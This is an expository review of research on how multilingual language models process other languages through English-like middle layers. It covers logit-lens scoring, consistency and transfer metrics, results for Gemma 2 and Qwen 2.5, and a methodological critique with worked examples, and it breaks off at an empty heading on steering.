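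A model can have a shared space for different languages without having a latent language. Wu and colleagues found no clear latent language in BLOOM, a model with a relatively balanced training mixture. The tokens nearest to its hidden states in the middle layers were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Even so, the hidden states for English and Chinese translations of the same sentence were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, and the difference was largest in the middle layers.

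In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models to find out whether a shared space needs a dominant language. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text. The English share ranged from 90% to 20%, with the rest split equally among the other four languages. Another model was trained without English.

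In place of the logit lens, they used cross-layer transcoders. These are auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward modules from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If $p_l(f)$ is the share of feature $f$'s activations that occur in language $l$, its multilingual score is the entropy

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

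rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower toward the end, whatever the mixture. The model without English had the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B, which Harrasse and colleagues included for comparison, also followed this pattern, but their 4-layer models did not.

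A dominant language is therefore not necessary for shared features, though it does affect them. As the English share of the training text grew, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84%. This is consistent with results from Japanese and Chinese models, in which languages share a space and the training mixture determines which language that space is closest to. Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space an architectural property, but small models of one design, trained on five languages, are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion.

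The researchers also tested the last phase by changing features in the late layers, where a small number were active on at least half of the tokens in one language. When they switched off one language's features and switched on another's, words in the second language rose sharply in the ranking, although getting the exact word usually took further adjustments. So much of the choice of output language seems to happen late.

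### Right answers that get lost in the last layers

A model that switches language in its late layers can make errors during the switch. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors by turning 2,619 facts in 17 languages into questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" They tested Llama 2 7B in 12 of the languages and a small version of BLOOM in seven. For the error analysis, they chose questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, so the model evidently knew the fact.

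At each layer, the researchers recorded the rank of the correct answer in the prompt's language, its English equivalent, and the wrong answer the model eventually gave. In Llama 2, both versions of the correct answer began to climb around layer 12. From about layer 28, the English version fell and words in the prompt's language overtook it. On questions the model got wrong, the correct answer climbed in the middle layers much as usual, but the wrong one overtook it during this switch. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers and then answered "多伦多" (Toronto). Asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, it went from "Amsterdam" to "La Haya" (The Hague).

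Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the switch. They replaced the model's last computations with a linear function, fitted separately for each language on questions that the model had answered correctly:

$$h_{\text{final}} \approx W h_n + b$$

This raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the same number of examples per fact type raised its average accuracy only to 72.3%.

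The improvement shows that the state before the shortcut often contained enough information for the correct answer. In Llama 2, however, the shortcut starts at layer 30, after the model has begun switching languages, so it bypasses only the end of the switch. When Wang and colleagues instead translated the lens's top tokens from the same layer, accuracy was just 13.9%, which they blame on the translation software. Single tokens are also often fragments of words, and by layer 30 some may already be in the output language. Average ranks also don't show how many of the errors follow the Ottawa pattern and how many begin earlier.

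The capital of Canada has different names in Chinese and English, so a model that has found the answer still has to produce it in the right language. A question with lettered options removes that step because the labels are the same in every language. If a model answers the insect question from Belebele correctly in Portuguese but not in Khmer, the error can't come from failing to switch into Khmer at the output. The model may have misunderstood the Khmer passage, failed to apply abilities it has in English, or chosen the right option but given the wrong letter.

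## Scoring answer choices in two languages at every layer

Lim and colleagues recorded which answer letter each model preferred at the final layer. At the intermediate layers, they scored the full wording of each option in both the prompt's language and English to see which language the hidden state was closer to.

### Models, prompts and layers

Lim and colleagues tested Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion. Both families were trained mostly on English. Alibaba also tuned Qwen 2.5 on instructions in other languages and says it supports 29 languages, which leaves out most of the 122 language variants in Belebele.

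The prompts are zero-shot, meaning they contain no solved examples. The opening instruction and the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" are always in English, and only the passage, question and options change language. In mHellaSwag, the start of the event replaces the question, and the four endings are the options. The model's answer is whichever of the four letters has the highest probability, even if another token is more probable.

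Lim and colleagues took a reading every four layers, counting back from the last. For the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, this gives eleven readings, at layers 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 42. These are enough to show a broad trend, but they could miss a short gap, such as the two layers between the patching and lens results in Olmo.

Repeating the study takes a modest amount of computing. Belebele has 109,800 prompts across its languages, so scoring four options in two languages produces nearly 880,000 scores per layer for each model. But every model fits on a single GPU, and Lim and colleagues needed about 200 hours of computing for all their experiments.

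### Agreement between the final answers

The first thing to measure is how similarly a model answers in two languages. For each question, Lim and colleagues rank the four options by the probability of their letters. They then join the ranks from all the questions into one long list per language, $\mathbf{k}_l$, which for Belebele has 3,600 entries. The consistency of two languages is the Spearman rank correlation between their lists:

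$$\mathrm{consistency}(l_1, l_2) = \rho(\mathbf{k}_{l_1}, \mathbf{k}_{l_2})$$

The Spearman rank correlation is 1 if the model always ranks the options in the same order in both languages, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are always reversed. Since every question has the same four ranks, the correlation across all questions equals the average of the correlations for the individual questions. For one question it is $1 - \sum d^2/10$, where $d$ is the difference between an option's ranks in the two languages.

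The table shows invented rankings for the insect question from Belebele, with two possible outcomes in Khmer.

| Option | Rank in Portuguese | Rank in Khmer, outcome 1 | Rank in Khmer, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding spaces | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Food supply | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Flight speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Finding mates | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Correlation with Portuguese | | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The correlation is 0.8 in outcome 1, where the model gives a different answer in Khmer, but only 0.2 in outcome 2, where it gives the same answer. The measure gives a swap between the top two options the same weight as a swap between the bottom two, so consistency can be low mainly because the order changes among options the model would not choose in either language. Lim and colleagues prefer this measure because they consider it more direct than an earlier one that scales the ranks with a softmax.

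Consistency also ignores whether the answers are right. Positive transfer covers only correct answers. If $F_l$ is the set of questions that the model answers correctly in language $l$, then

$$\mathrm{tr}^+(l_1, l_2) = \frac{|F_{l_1} \cap F_{l_2}|}{|F_{l_1}|}$$

Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly in English and five in Swahili, with four correct in both languages. Positive transfer from English to Swahili is 4/8, or 0.5. From Swahili to English it is 4/5, or 0.8.

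We would expect exactly these numbers even if no knowledge passed between the two languages. Suppose a model gets 80% of all questions right in English, and which questions it gets right in English is unrelated to which it gets right in Swahili. On average, it will then also get 80% of the five questions it can answer in Swahili right in English, so positive transfer equals accuracy in the receiving language. For Qwen 2.5 3B on Belebele, the average positive transfer was 0.60 and the average accuracy was 52%, so most of the transfer would appear without any shared knowledge. Part of the rest probably arises because some questions are easy in every language.

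Negative transfer is the share of the wrong answers in one language for which the model gives the same wrong answer in the other:

$$\mathrm{tr}^-(l_1, l_2) = \frac{|\text{questions with the same wrong answer in } l_1 \text{ and } l_2|}{|\text{questions answered wrongly in } l_1|}$$

In the example, the model gets two questions wrong in English and five in Swahili, including one that it gets wrong in both. If it picks the same wrong option for that question in both languages, negative transfer is 0.5 from English and 0.2 from Swahili. If it picks different options, both values are zero. A good model has high positive and low negative transfer, but a model that repeats its English mistakes in Swahili also scores well on consistency.

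Lim and colleagues compute their overall figures by averaging over every pair of different languages. Belebele's 122 variants make 14,762 pairs if each direction counts separately, and only 242 of them include English. The averages are therefore a poor measure of transfer from English in particular.

Lim and colleagues adapted positive transfer from *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024), a study of factual questions. On questions with four options, a model that guesses in Swahili will still get a quarter right, and these count as positive transfer whenever its English answer is also right. Ifergan and colleagues also used knowledge editing, a family of methods for changing a single fact in a model, to measure how far languages share a stored answer. They found that a model can be highly consistent across languages without sharing a representation between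 them, particularly when the languages have different scripts. Researchers therefore have to look at a model's hidden states as well as its answers to find out whether it works in a shared space.

### Scoring a phrase one token at a time

The logit lens gives a distribution over the next token, but an answer choice such as "Hiding spaces" has at least two tokens. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing short words and looking only at how they begin. For longer answers, Lim and colleagues adopted a procedure from Zhong and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues needed it because words outside a model's main language often take several tokens, and a single Chinese or Japanese character often has no clear meaning on its own.

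Suppose the tokenizer splits the Portuguese option "Esconderijos" into "Es", "conder" and "ijos". At layer 22, say, the researcher first reads the probability of "Es" from the hidden state at the end of "Answer:". Then "Es" goes into the input after the prompt, and the lens gives the probability of "conder" at the new last position, again at layer 22. With "conder" added as well, it gives the probability of "ijos". For an option $w$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ after the prompt $q$, the probability at layer $\ell$ is the product

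$$P_\ell(w \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\ell(x_i \mid q, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p_\ell$ is the lens distribution at the position just before $x_i$. In practice, one run over the prompt and the whole option is enough, because no position can attend to later ones. The same run also supplies the states at every layer.

The researcher then keeps the Portuguese prompt and scores "Hiding spaces" the same way. The phrase comes from the English version of the benchmark, so no new translation is needed. Scoring all four options in both languages gives eight scores per question at each layer.

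### The native-to-English log ratio

To see which language a hidden state is closer to, Lim and colleagues compare the scores of the options in the prompt's language, which they call native, with those of the English translations:

$$r_\ell = \log \frac{P_\ell(\text{native options})}{P_\ell(\text{English options})}$$

They interpret a positive value as a sign that the model is working in a native-language subspace, and a negative value as a sign that it is in the shared space near English.

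A product of token probabilities shrinks as an option gets longer, so the log ratio also depends on how many tokens each version of an option has. Zhong and colleagues used the product without correcting for length. Lim and colleagues normalise for length, but their expression adds the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. A sum corrects for length only if it is then divided by the number of tokens, so they probably mean the average probability per token.

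This choice can reverse the result. Suppose the three tokens of a native option have probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.6, and the two tokens of its English translation have 0.05 and 0.3.

| Scoring rule | Native option | English option | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.006 | 0.015 | −0.92 |
| Sum, without division | 1.12 | 0.35 | +1.16 |
| Average probability per token | 0.373 | 0.175 | +0.76 |
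| Average log-probability, converted back | 0.182 | 0.122 | +0.39 |

The English option is 2.5 times as probable as the native one by the product, but the native option scores 2.1 times as high by the average. The model is less likely to start the native option, but once it has, the next tokens are easy to predict, and the average weights them as heavily as the first.

The last row of the table is the usual way to normalise by tokens. *Multiple choice normalization*, a note from the research group EleutherAI, describes it alongside several alternatives. EleutherAI's popular program for testing language models leaves it out because the score depends on how a tokenizer splits the text. Two models could give every string the same probability and still get different scores. In a multilingual study, the same problem can arise within one model, because the tokenizer may split Portuguese more finely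 than English.

EleutherAI divides by the number of bytes instead, which makes scores on the same text comparable between models with different tokenizers, but doesn't make scores comparable between languages. In UTF-8, the Chinese word for flower, 花, takes three bytes, the English word six and the Hindi word, फूल, nine. If all three had the same total log-probability, the Hindi word would get the best score only because of its script.

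Anyone replicating the work also has to decide how to combine the four options. Adding up their scores before taking the logarithm lets the most probable option dominate, while averaging four separate log ratios gives each option equal weight. Lim and colleagues refer only to native and English "choices", which fits either method, and their paper doesn't link to code that would settle this. It is safest to calculate the log ratio in several ways and check whether its sign stays the same.

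### Latent accuracy in two languages

The log ratio doesn't show whether the model is close to the right answer. In a Portuguese prompt, all four Portuguese options could score higher than their English translations, and the wrong ones by as much as the right one. Lim and colleagues therefore also calculate latent accuracy at each layer, once from the normalised scores of the four native-language options and once from those of the four English ones.

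Comparing options within one language avoids some of the difficulties of the log ratio. A tokenizer that splits Khmer into many pieces does so for all four Khmer options. This adds noise but does not favor the right answer, unless correct options are systematically longer or shorter than the others.

The English ranking is especially informative when the prompt is in another language, because the prompt does not contain the English options. If the lens ranks "Hiding spaces" first for a Khmer question, the state must contain some information that links the Khmer text to that English phrase. Over many questions, the only other explanation for a score above chance is that the correct options can be recognised from their English wording alone, which is unlikely in Belebele.

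### Copying from the list of options

The log ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to the language a model works in. Lim and colleagues report no controls for this, so these problems are inferred from the prompts and formulas, and the size of their effects is unknown.

Copying may be the most serious problem. The Portuguese prompt lists "Esconderijos" as an option but does not contain "Hiding spaces". Once "Es" is in the input, the model can use attention to copy the rest of the word from the list without using its meaning. It can't copy the English phrase, and equally good translations, such as "hiding places" and "places to hide", would take some of the probability. Both effects raise the log ratio.

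Lim and colleagues conclude from the log ratio that larger models work more in the prompt's own language. But if larger models are better at copying, their log ratio could be higher than that of smaller models even if both work in the same language. Copying can change a trace. For example, when Llama 2 only had to repeat a Chinese word, Wendler and colleagues did not find the usual lead for English.

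One control would be to score each option using a Portuguese paraphrase that doesn't appear in the prompt. Another would be to list the options in both languages, so that the model could copy either version. If the larger models' log ratio fell sharply in these tests, much of their apparent preference for Portuguese would come from copying.

### Scoring words when the prompt requests a letter

In the last layers, a model that follows the instruction will give nearly all its probability after "Answer:" to the four letters, leaving very little for the first token of any option's wording. This need not change the log ratio from the product, because the scores in both languages can fall by the same factor, but it does change the log ratio from the average. Suppose the first tokens in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0005 instead of 0.02 and 0.05. The log ratio from the product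 would still be −0.92, while the one from the average would rise from +0.76 to +0.89.

In this case, the first token has almost no influence on the average, which depends almost entirely on how predictable the later tokens of each option are. When the model predicts those tokens, the input already contains part of a Portuguese or English word. They can therefore show how well the model continues a phrase in each language, but not which language it would have started in.

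Lim and colleagues defend their method by noting that a written answer could be sampled from the same token probabilities, though such an answer would be very unlikely with this prompt. Their method is easier to defend in the middle layers. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B represented the chosen option before its letter, and if Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 do the same, their middle layers may contain something closer to an option's wording than to its label.

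A researcher can use the data to rank the options at the final layer by letter score and by wording score, then count how often the same option comes first in both rankings. If the top options often differ, the wording scores don't reliably indicate the answer the model gives.

### English instructions and uneven tokens

Copying favors the native language, but the English template could favor English. Even a Khmer prompt starts with an English instruction and ends with an English word, where the first reading is taken. Wendler and colleagues found English in the middle layers with prompts that contained none, so a template cannot be the only cause, but it may add to the effect. Zero is therefore a somewhat arbitrary dividing line, because a layer with a log ratio slightly below zero might have been above it with a Khmer template. A large change from one layer to another is better evidence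 than the sign at any single layer.

Some options in mMMLU, such as years and formulas, are identical in both languages, so their log ratio is exactly zero at every layer. Many such options would pull the average toward zero. Related languages that share many words cause a milder version of this problem, as Zhong and colleagues suspected for the French model Lucie.

Comparing languages is even harder because words in a language that is rare in the training text tend to be split into more tokens. Averaging gives the easily predicted later tokens a lot of weight, which can raise the log ratio. The model is also usually less accurate in such a language because it has seen less of it. Lim and colleagues report that languages with a higher log ratio tend to have lower accuracy, and tokenization could produce part of this correlation even if the model did not work differently in those languages.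 Controlling for the number of tokens per option would show how much of the correlation remains.

Scoring only the first token would remove the problem of length, but it often couldn't distinguish between options that start with the same word. Comparing models within one family is safer, because all sizes of Gemma 2 split a given option into the same tokens. Even then, larger models may be better at predicting the later tokens.

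A further test would use options from unrelated questions. Given the Portuguese insect question, a researcher could score the Portuguese and English wordings of an answer about a railway, neither of which would be in the prompt. If the Portuguese wording still scored much higher, the model would be predicting more Portuguese text regardless of whether it answered the question. Subtracting the railway answer's log ratio from that of the real options would remove much of the influence of the template and the tokenizer, but not that of copying.

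## What the traces of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 showed

Qwen 2.5 3B answered 51.7% of the Belebele questions correctly, averaged over the 122 language variants. Yet when Lim and colleagues compared how it ranked the options in pairs of languages, the average correlation was only 0.276. The table shows their results for this model on all three benchmarks. The figures in parentheses are rough estimates of what each measure would be if the model's answers in two languages had nothing in common except how often they were right.

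| Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Positive transfer | Negative transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 51.7% ± 17.9 | 0.276 (0.08) | 0.599 (0.52) | 0.278 (0.16) |
| mMMLU | 47.8% ± 9.1 | 0.423 (0.06) | 0.662 (0.48) | 0.440 (0.17) |
| mHellaSwag | 52.9% ± 14.1 | 0.418 (0.08) | 0.663 (0.53) | 0.385 (0.16) |

The baseline for positive transfer is the average accuracy. The baseline for negative transfer is a third of the error rate, since a wrong answer can be any of three options. The baseline for consistency is slightly above zero because the correct option tends to rank high in both languages.

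The model makes the same mistakes in different languages about twice as often as the baseline predicts. Easy questions can explain shared correct answers but not shared mistakes. However, some wrong options may be tempting in every language, and a model that chooses A whenever it is unsure would also repeat its mistakes in many languages.

Consistency is lowest on Belebele, even though the model is more accurate there than on mMMLU. The choice of languages probably explains much of this. Even if Belebele includes all 29 languages that Qwen 2.5 supports, only 5.5% of its language pairs are between two supported languages. The average is therefore a poor measure of how well the model's Spanish answers agree with its Portuguese ones.

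The larger models are more accurate, but their accuracy varies more from language to language, and Lim and colleagues report that consistency and transfer improve little relative to the increase in size. Even a small improvement in positive transfer may only reflect higher accuracy, because the lowest possible value rises with accuracy. If a model gets 80% of the questions right in each of two languages, it must get at least 60% right in both, so positive transfer can't be below 0.75 (60/80).

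Lim and colleagues think this is a problem for the idea that models answer every question through English. If models did so, their answers in other languages should converge on their English answers as they get better at those languages.

### Which languages share correct answers

For Gemma 2 9B, Lim and colleagues calculated positive transfer between every pair of languages in mMMLU. Transfer was relatively high between Hindi and Bengali, and among Portuguese, Spanish and Italian. Indonesian shared more correct answers with the European languages than with Chinese, Japanese or Korean. It isn't related to any of these languages, but it uses the Latin alphabet, as the European ones do, so Lim and colleagues conclude that a common script helps. Script can't be the whole explanation, because Hindi and Bengali are written in different scripts.

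*MuBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers 61 languages, also found stable patterns of agreement between languages within each model.

Swahili and Yoruba received the least transfer from other languages. Lim and colleagues write that what a model has learned in other languages remains inaccessible in Yoruba even in larger models. The measure may exaggerate this, because transfer into a language depends heavily on accuracy in that language. Suppose a model scores 75% in Spanish and 30% in Yoruba, and that transfer from English is 0.85 into Spanish and 0.36 into Yoruba. Transfer is then 13% above the model's accuracy in Spanish and 20% above its accuracy in Yoruba, so relative to chance, its English answers would predict its Yoruba answers slightly better than its Spanish ones. Dividing each transfer value by accuracy in the receiving language would show how much of the pattern is due to script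 and language family.

### From the prompt's language to English and back

In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the native-to-English log ratio follows a U shape across the layers. The early layers are closer to the prompt's language. The ratio falls below zero in the middle layers, which means they are closer to English, and rises above zero again near the top.

In Gemma 2 27B, by contrast, the native options score higher than the English ones from layer 22 of 46 onwards. Lim and colleagues describe a similar trend in the two larger Qwen models, where the native options apparently overtake the English ones at layer 4 of 28 in the 7B model and layer 40 of 64 in the 32B model. They conclude that larger models work in native-language subspaces, while smaller ones work mostly in the shared space near English.

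The number of parameters can't be the only cause, because Qwen 7B behaves like the larger models, while Gemma 9B, which is bigger, behaves like the smaller ones. Google also trained the Gemma models on different amounts of text, with 13 trillion tokens for the 27B model, 8 trillion for the 9B and 2 trillion for the 2B, and it trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger model's predictions. More text in each language, rather than more parameters, could have strengthened the native wording.

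The curves are averages over languages, so they may not describe any particular language. If the log ratio were +1 in half of the languages and −0.6 in the other half, the average would be +0.2, and the model would seem to favor the native wording in general. Separate curves for Portuguese, Khmer and Yoruba would show whether larger models change which wording they favor in every language or only in those they perform well in.

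Gemma 2 27B had seemed strongly English-centered when Schut and colleagues had it write open-ended Mandarin sentences. Both results can be right, because Schut and colleagues' method could count a word as passing through English even if a Mandarin token scored higher. Their prompts also had no list of options to copy from. If copying raises the native-language scores in larger models, that would produce the same disagreement.

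### Why the English wording gives better answers

Latent accuracy was noisy, but on all three benchmarks it rose above chance (25%) in the higher layers. Ranking the options by their English wording usually gave a higher and steadier score than ranking them by their wording in the prompt.

The hidden states therefore link the prompt to the English wording, but the scores are averages, so this may be true only of the languages the model handles best.

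Lim and colleagues conclude that implicit processing in English is more accurate and stable than in the prompt's own language. But the two scores come from the same prompt and differ only in the option the researcher adds after "Answer:", so the hidden states up to that point are identical. The comparison therefore shows that English wording reads the answer out of those states better, but it can't show that the model ran a separate English process that worked better than one in the prompt's language.

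English could be the better readout for mundane reasons. English options tend to have fewer tokens, which leaves less room for noise, and the model was trained on far more English than Portuguese text. Copying may also contribute. The Portuguese prompt lists all four Portuguese options, so the model can complete the wrong ones as easily as the right one, which narrows the differences between their scores. The English options aren't in the prompt, so the model has to predict them from their meaning. If Portuguese paraphrases had nearly the same latent accuracy as the English options, much of the advantage of English would be due to the prompt listing the Portuguese options.

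### How far the languages overlap

The log ratio compares only two languages, so a state that is far from English could still be in a shared space. Harrasse and colleagues found shared features even in a model trained without English. Trinley and colleagues found that Aya-23 draws on related languages when it translates, instead of relying on English alone. A Portuguese question might therefore produce middle-layer states that are close to Spanish, which the log ratio would not show.

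The same problem arises with Qwen and Chinese. Lim and colleagues describe Qwen's training as primarily English, but their introduction cites it as an example of a model trained on Chinese. Scoring the Chinese wording of each option when the prompt is in another language would show whether Qwen has a second center.

Lim and colleagues also compared the hidden states without converting them into tokens. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the states for 50 parallel Belebele questions. Plotting the states along these directions shows whether the languages overlap or form separate clusters.

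In Gemma 2 9B, the states form clusters by language in the early layers and mostly overlap between layers 18 and 38. In the final layer, they separate into Latin-script and non-Latin-script groups. The Yoruba states are the last to approach those of the other languages and never fully overlap with them.

In Gemma 2 27B, the languages overlap only partly between layers 14 and 26, then form tighter clusters. In Qwen 2.5, the languages also overlap more in the middle layers of the 3-billion-parameter model than in those of the 32-billion-parameter one. The plots support the conclusion about model size, and they don't depend on option length or on the scores of native and English tokens. However, they don't match the log ratio exactly. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, the log ratio already favors the native wording, but the languages still partly overlap in the plot.

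Separate clusters don't necessarily mean that a model processes the questions separately. Suppose the hidden state for question $q$ in language $l$ is the sum of a part that depends only on the question and a part that depends only on the language:

$$h_l(q) = c(q) + b_l$$

If the language part $b_l$ is large, the plot will show one tight cluster per language. But the questions are arranged the same way within each cluster, and the shared part $c(q)$ contains everything the model has computed about them, so the model could use the same information in Portuguese and Yoruba.

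In the final layer of Gemma 2 9B, the states separate by script. The correct answer doesn't explain this, because the required output is one of the same four letters in every language. The separation may reflect tokens that the model assigns some probability but doesn't output, such as a word in the prompt's script.

To check this, a researcher could subtract each language's average state and test whether the state for a Portuguese question is closer to its English version than to the other 49 English questions. If larger models still did worse than smaller ones on this test, that would be stronger evidence that they represent the questions themselves differently in each language.

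### Does moving away from English cost accuracy?

Lim and colleagues then asked whether a model does worse in the languages where it leans more toward the native wording. For each model and benchmark, they calculated the Pearson correlation of the languages' mean log ratios with accuracy, consistency and the positive transfer each language received from the others. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that languages with a higher log ratio tend to have worse results. An asterisk marks correlations significant at the 5% level.

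| Model | mMMLU consistency | mMMLU transfer | mHellaSwag accuracy | mHellaSwag consistency | mHellaSwag transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.9* | −0.9* | −0.2 | −1.0* | −1.0* |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8* | −0.9* | −0.9* |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.6* | −0.7* | −0.9* | −0.9* | −0.9* |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.6* | −0.6* | −0.9* | −0.9* | −1.0* |
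| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9* | −0.9* | −0.9* |

All but three of these correlations are negative. Consistency and transfer give nearly the same values, so they are closer to one result than two.

Lim and colleagues conclude that the effect weakens as models grow, perhaps because larger models can store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language. The mMMLU results fit this, and so do Qwen's results on Belebele, where the correlation with consistency goes from −0.4 in the 3-billion-parameter model to −0.2 and then 0.0 in the largest, and the correlation with transfer goes from −0.5 to −0.1 and then 0.0. On mHellaSwag, however, Qwen's correlations stay around −0.9 at every size. Greater capacity also can't explain why Gemma's correlations on mHellaSwag go from −1.0 in the smallest model to about zero in the middle one and back to −0.9 in the largest.

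Gemma 2 2B has another odd result on mHellaSwag, where the log ratio is almost perfectly correlated with consistency but hardly at all with accuracy. One possible reason is that the model prefers certain letters. If a small model were mostly guessing, its accuracy would be about 25% in every language. But its answers would still agree across languages in which it preferred the same letter, so correct answers would seem to transfer between them.

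Each language contributes only one point to these correlations, so the number of languages limits their precision. For a correlation $r$ based on $n$ independent languages, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With the 15 languages of mMMLU, a correlation of −0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.85 to −0.13, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. The apparent weakening from −0.6 in the smaller Qwen model to −0.4 in the larger one is well within this range. With the 10 languages of mHellaSwag, a correlation of −0.9 has an interval from −0.98 to −0.62, which is still clearly negative. A correlation of zero has an interval from −0.63 to 0.63.

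The real uncertainty is greater because languages aren't independent. Spanish, Portuguese and Italian are so similar that together they provide little more information than one of them alone. A single unusual language can also create a correlation. If 14 languages showed no relationship, and Yoruba were four standard deviations above the average of the others in log ratio and four below it in accuracy, the correlation across all 15 would be −0.52. Recalculating the correlation with each language left out in turn would reveal such a case.

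Belebele gives the most precise estimates because it has so many languages. If all 122 variants were independent, the interval for a correlation of zero would run from −0.18 to 0.18. Any linear relationship between the log ratio and consistency on Belebele is therefore probably weak for Qwen 2.5 32B. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the correlation of −0.4 is clearly different from zero, but the log ratio accounts for only 16% of the variation in consistency between languages.

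### The amount of text in each language

Lim and colleagues say in their abstract that models are inconsistent and less accurate because they rely on the subspaces of individual languages. Correlations across languages can't establish that cause, because the amount of training text in each language could affect both how much a model relies on that language's subspace and how consistent and accurate its answers are.

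A model that has seen little Yoruba will answer Yoruba questions badly. It may also have a higher log ratio in Yoruba for reasons that don't themselves make its answers worse, such as the way the tokenizer splits words in rare languages. And it may have learned only weak links between Yoruba words and their English translations, which would lower the English scores.

The size of such an effect is easy to estimate. If the amount of text influences both the log ratio and accuracy, and the two are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the amount of text:

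$$r_{\text{ratio, accuracy}} = r_{\text{ratio, text}} \times r_{\text{text, accuracy}}$$

If the two correlations were −0.7 and 0.8, for example, their product would be −0.56, close to what Lim and colleagues found for the smaller Qwen models on mMMLU. A correlation of −0.9 is harder to explain this way, because at least one of the two would have to be about 0.95 or higher in magnitude.

Neither Google nor Alibaba has published how much text in each language it used to train its models, but each language's share of a public web crawl could serve as a substitute. If the correlation disappeared after adjusting for this share, training data would be the more likely explanation.

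*MuBench* trained six models of 1.2 billion parameters on English and Chinese, with varying amounts of parallel text (passages paired with their translations). Parallel text improved both accuracy and consistency, especially when one of the two languages dominated the training. It may have drawn the two languages into a shared space, as Lim and colleagues would expect, or simply taught the model more of the weaker language. Applying the logit lens to the six models would help to distinguish these explanations.

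A better test would compare questions within one language. If native-language processing causes errors, the model should fail more often on the Portuguese questions where its log ratio is highest. The amount of Portuguese in the training text is the same for all of these questions, so it couldn't explain the difference. Question difficulty still could, but the researcher could control for it by checking whether the model answers the same questions correctly in English. Lim and colleagues' runs already contain the data for this test.

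### How a model can become more accurate and more language-specific

Larger models have higher log ratios and are more accurate, but within a model a higher log ratio usually goes with lower accuracy. These invented figures show how both patterns can hold.

| Model | Language | Log ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Spanish | −0.6 | 60% |
| Small | Yoruba | −0.2 | 30% |
| Large | Spanish | 0.3 | 85% |
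| Large | Yoruba | 0.7 | 40% |

In both models, the log ratio is higher and accuracy is lower in Yoruba than in Spanish. But the large model has a higher log ratio and better accuracy than the small one in both languages. The larger size may have improved accuracy in some other way, by enough to outweigh a loss from the move away from English, or the move may have had no effect on accuracy.

Lim and colleagues favor an explanation based on capacity. A small model has to use the same parameters for many languages, so it relies on the shared space, while a large one has room to store what it learns in Portuguese separately from what it learns in English. This fits Ifergan and colleagues' finding that a model can give the same answer in two languages without using a shared representation of it. Lim and colleagues also point to earlier tests of Qwen 2.5, in which the transfer of facts between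 languages improved with size only up to 14 billion parameters.

Separate storage makes the most sense for mMMLU, which tests knowledge. A model that learned a fact about Brazilian history from Portuguese text might be able to answer a question about it only in Portuguese. Separate storage makes less sense for Belebele, where the passage contains the answer. There, a large model would need separate reading skills for each language, or it may understand every language better. It could also be using shared skills while the lens picks up more of the prompt's wording.

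If larger models do store knowledge separately for each language, they should get more mMMLU questions right in Portuguese but wrong in English than we would expect from their accuracy in each language. Facts about Brazil and Portugal would be good to test.

### Small divergences between similar states

In *From Representation to Choice*, Bhatt, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also gave models the same mMMLU questions in different languages. They tracked each decision as a path with many steps, from the first token to the final answer choice, and measured where the paths for different languages moved apart or came together. Bhatt, Joshi and Modi had worked together on the earlier study of latent accuracy and intrinsic dimension in English.

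Different languages had highly similar activation spaces, meaning their hidden states occupied much the same region. But subtle differences emerged as the decision moved through the layers. Bhatt and colleagues interpret this as a balance between a shared understanding of the question and decision-making that depends on the language.

This picture is closer to a shared process with local differences than to the separate subspaces that Lim and colleagues describe in larger models. The two can be compatible, because similar states can still lead to different answers. Suppose the Portuguese and Yoruba versions of a question share a component of length 10, and each also has a component of length 2 of its own, at right angles to everything else. The cosine similarity of the two states is

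$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 2^2} \approx 0.96$$

They are nearly identical by this measure, but the model's choice between B and C depends only on the direction that separates the two letters in the unembedding matrix. If the shared component slightly favors B and the Yoruba component strongly favors C, the model will answer B in Portuguese and C in Yoruba.

A small difference can therefore matter more than a large one that doesn't affect the letters. A researcher could measure this by projecting the difference between the two states onto the direction that separates B from C. If languages form distant clusters but the projection is close to zero, their separation isn't directly changing the answer at that layer, though it may still affect the answer through later layers.

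## Steering the middle layers toward English

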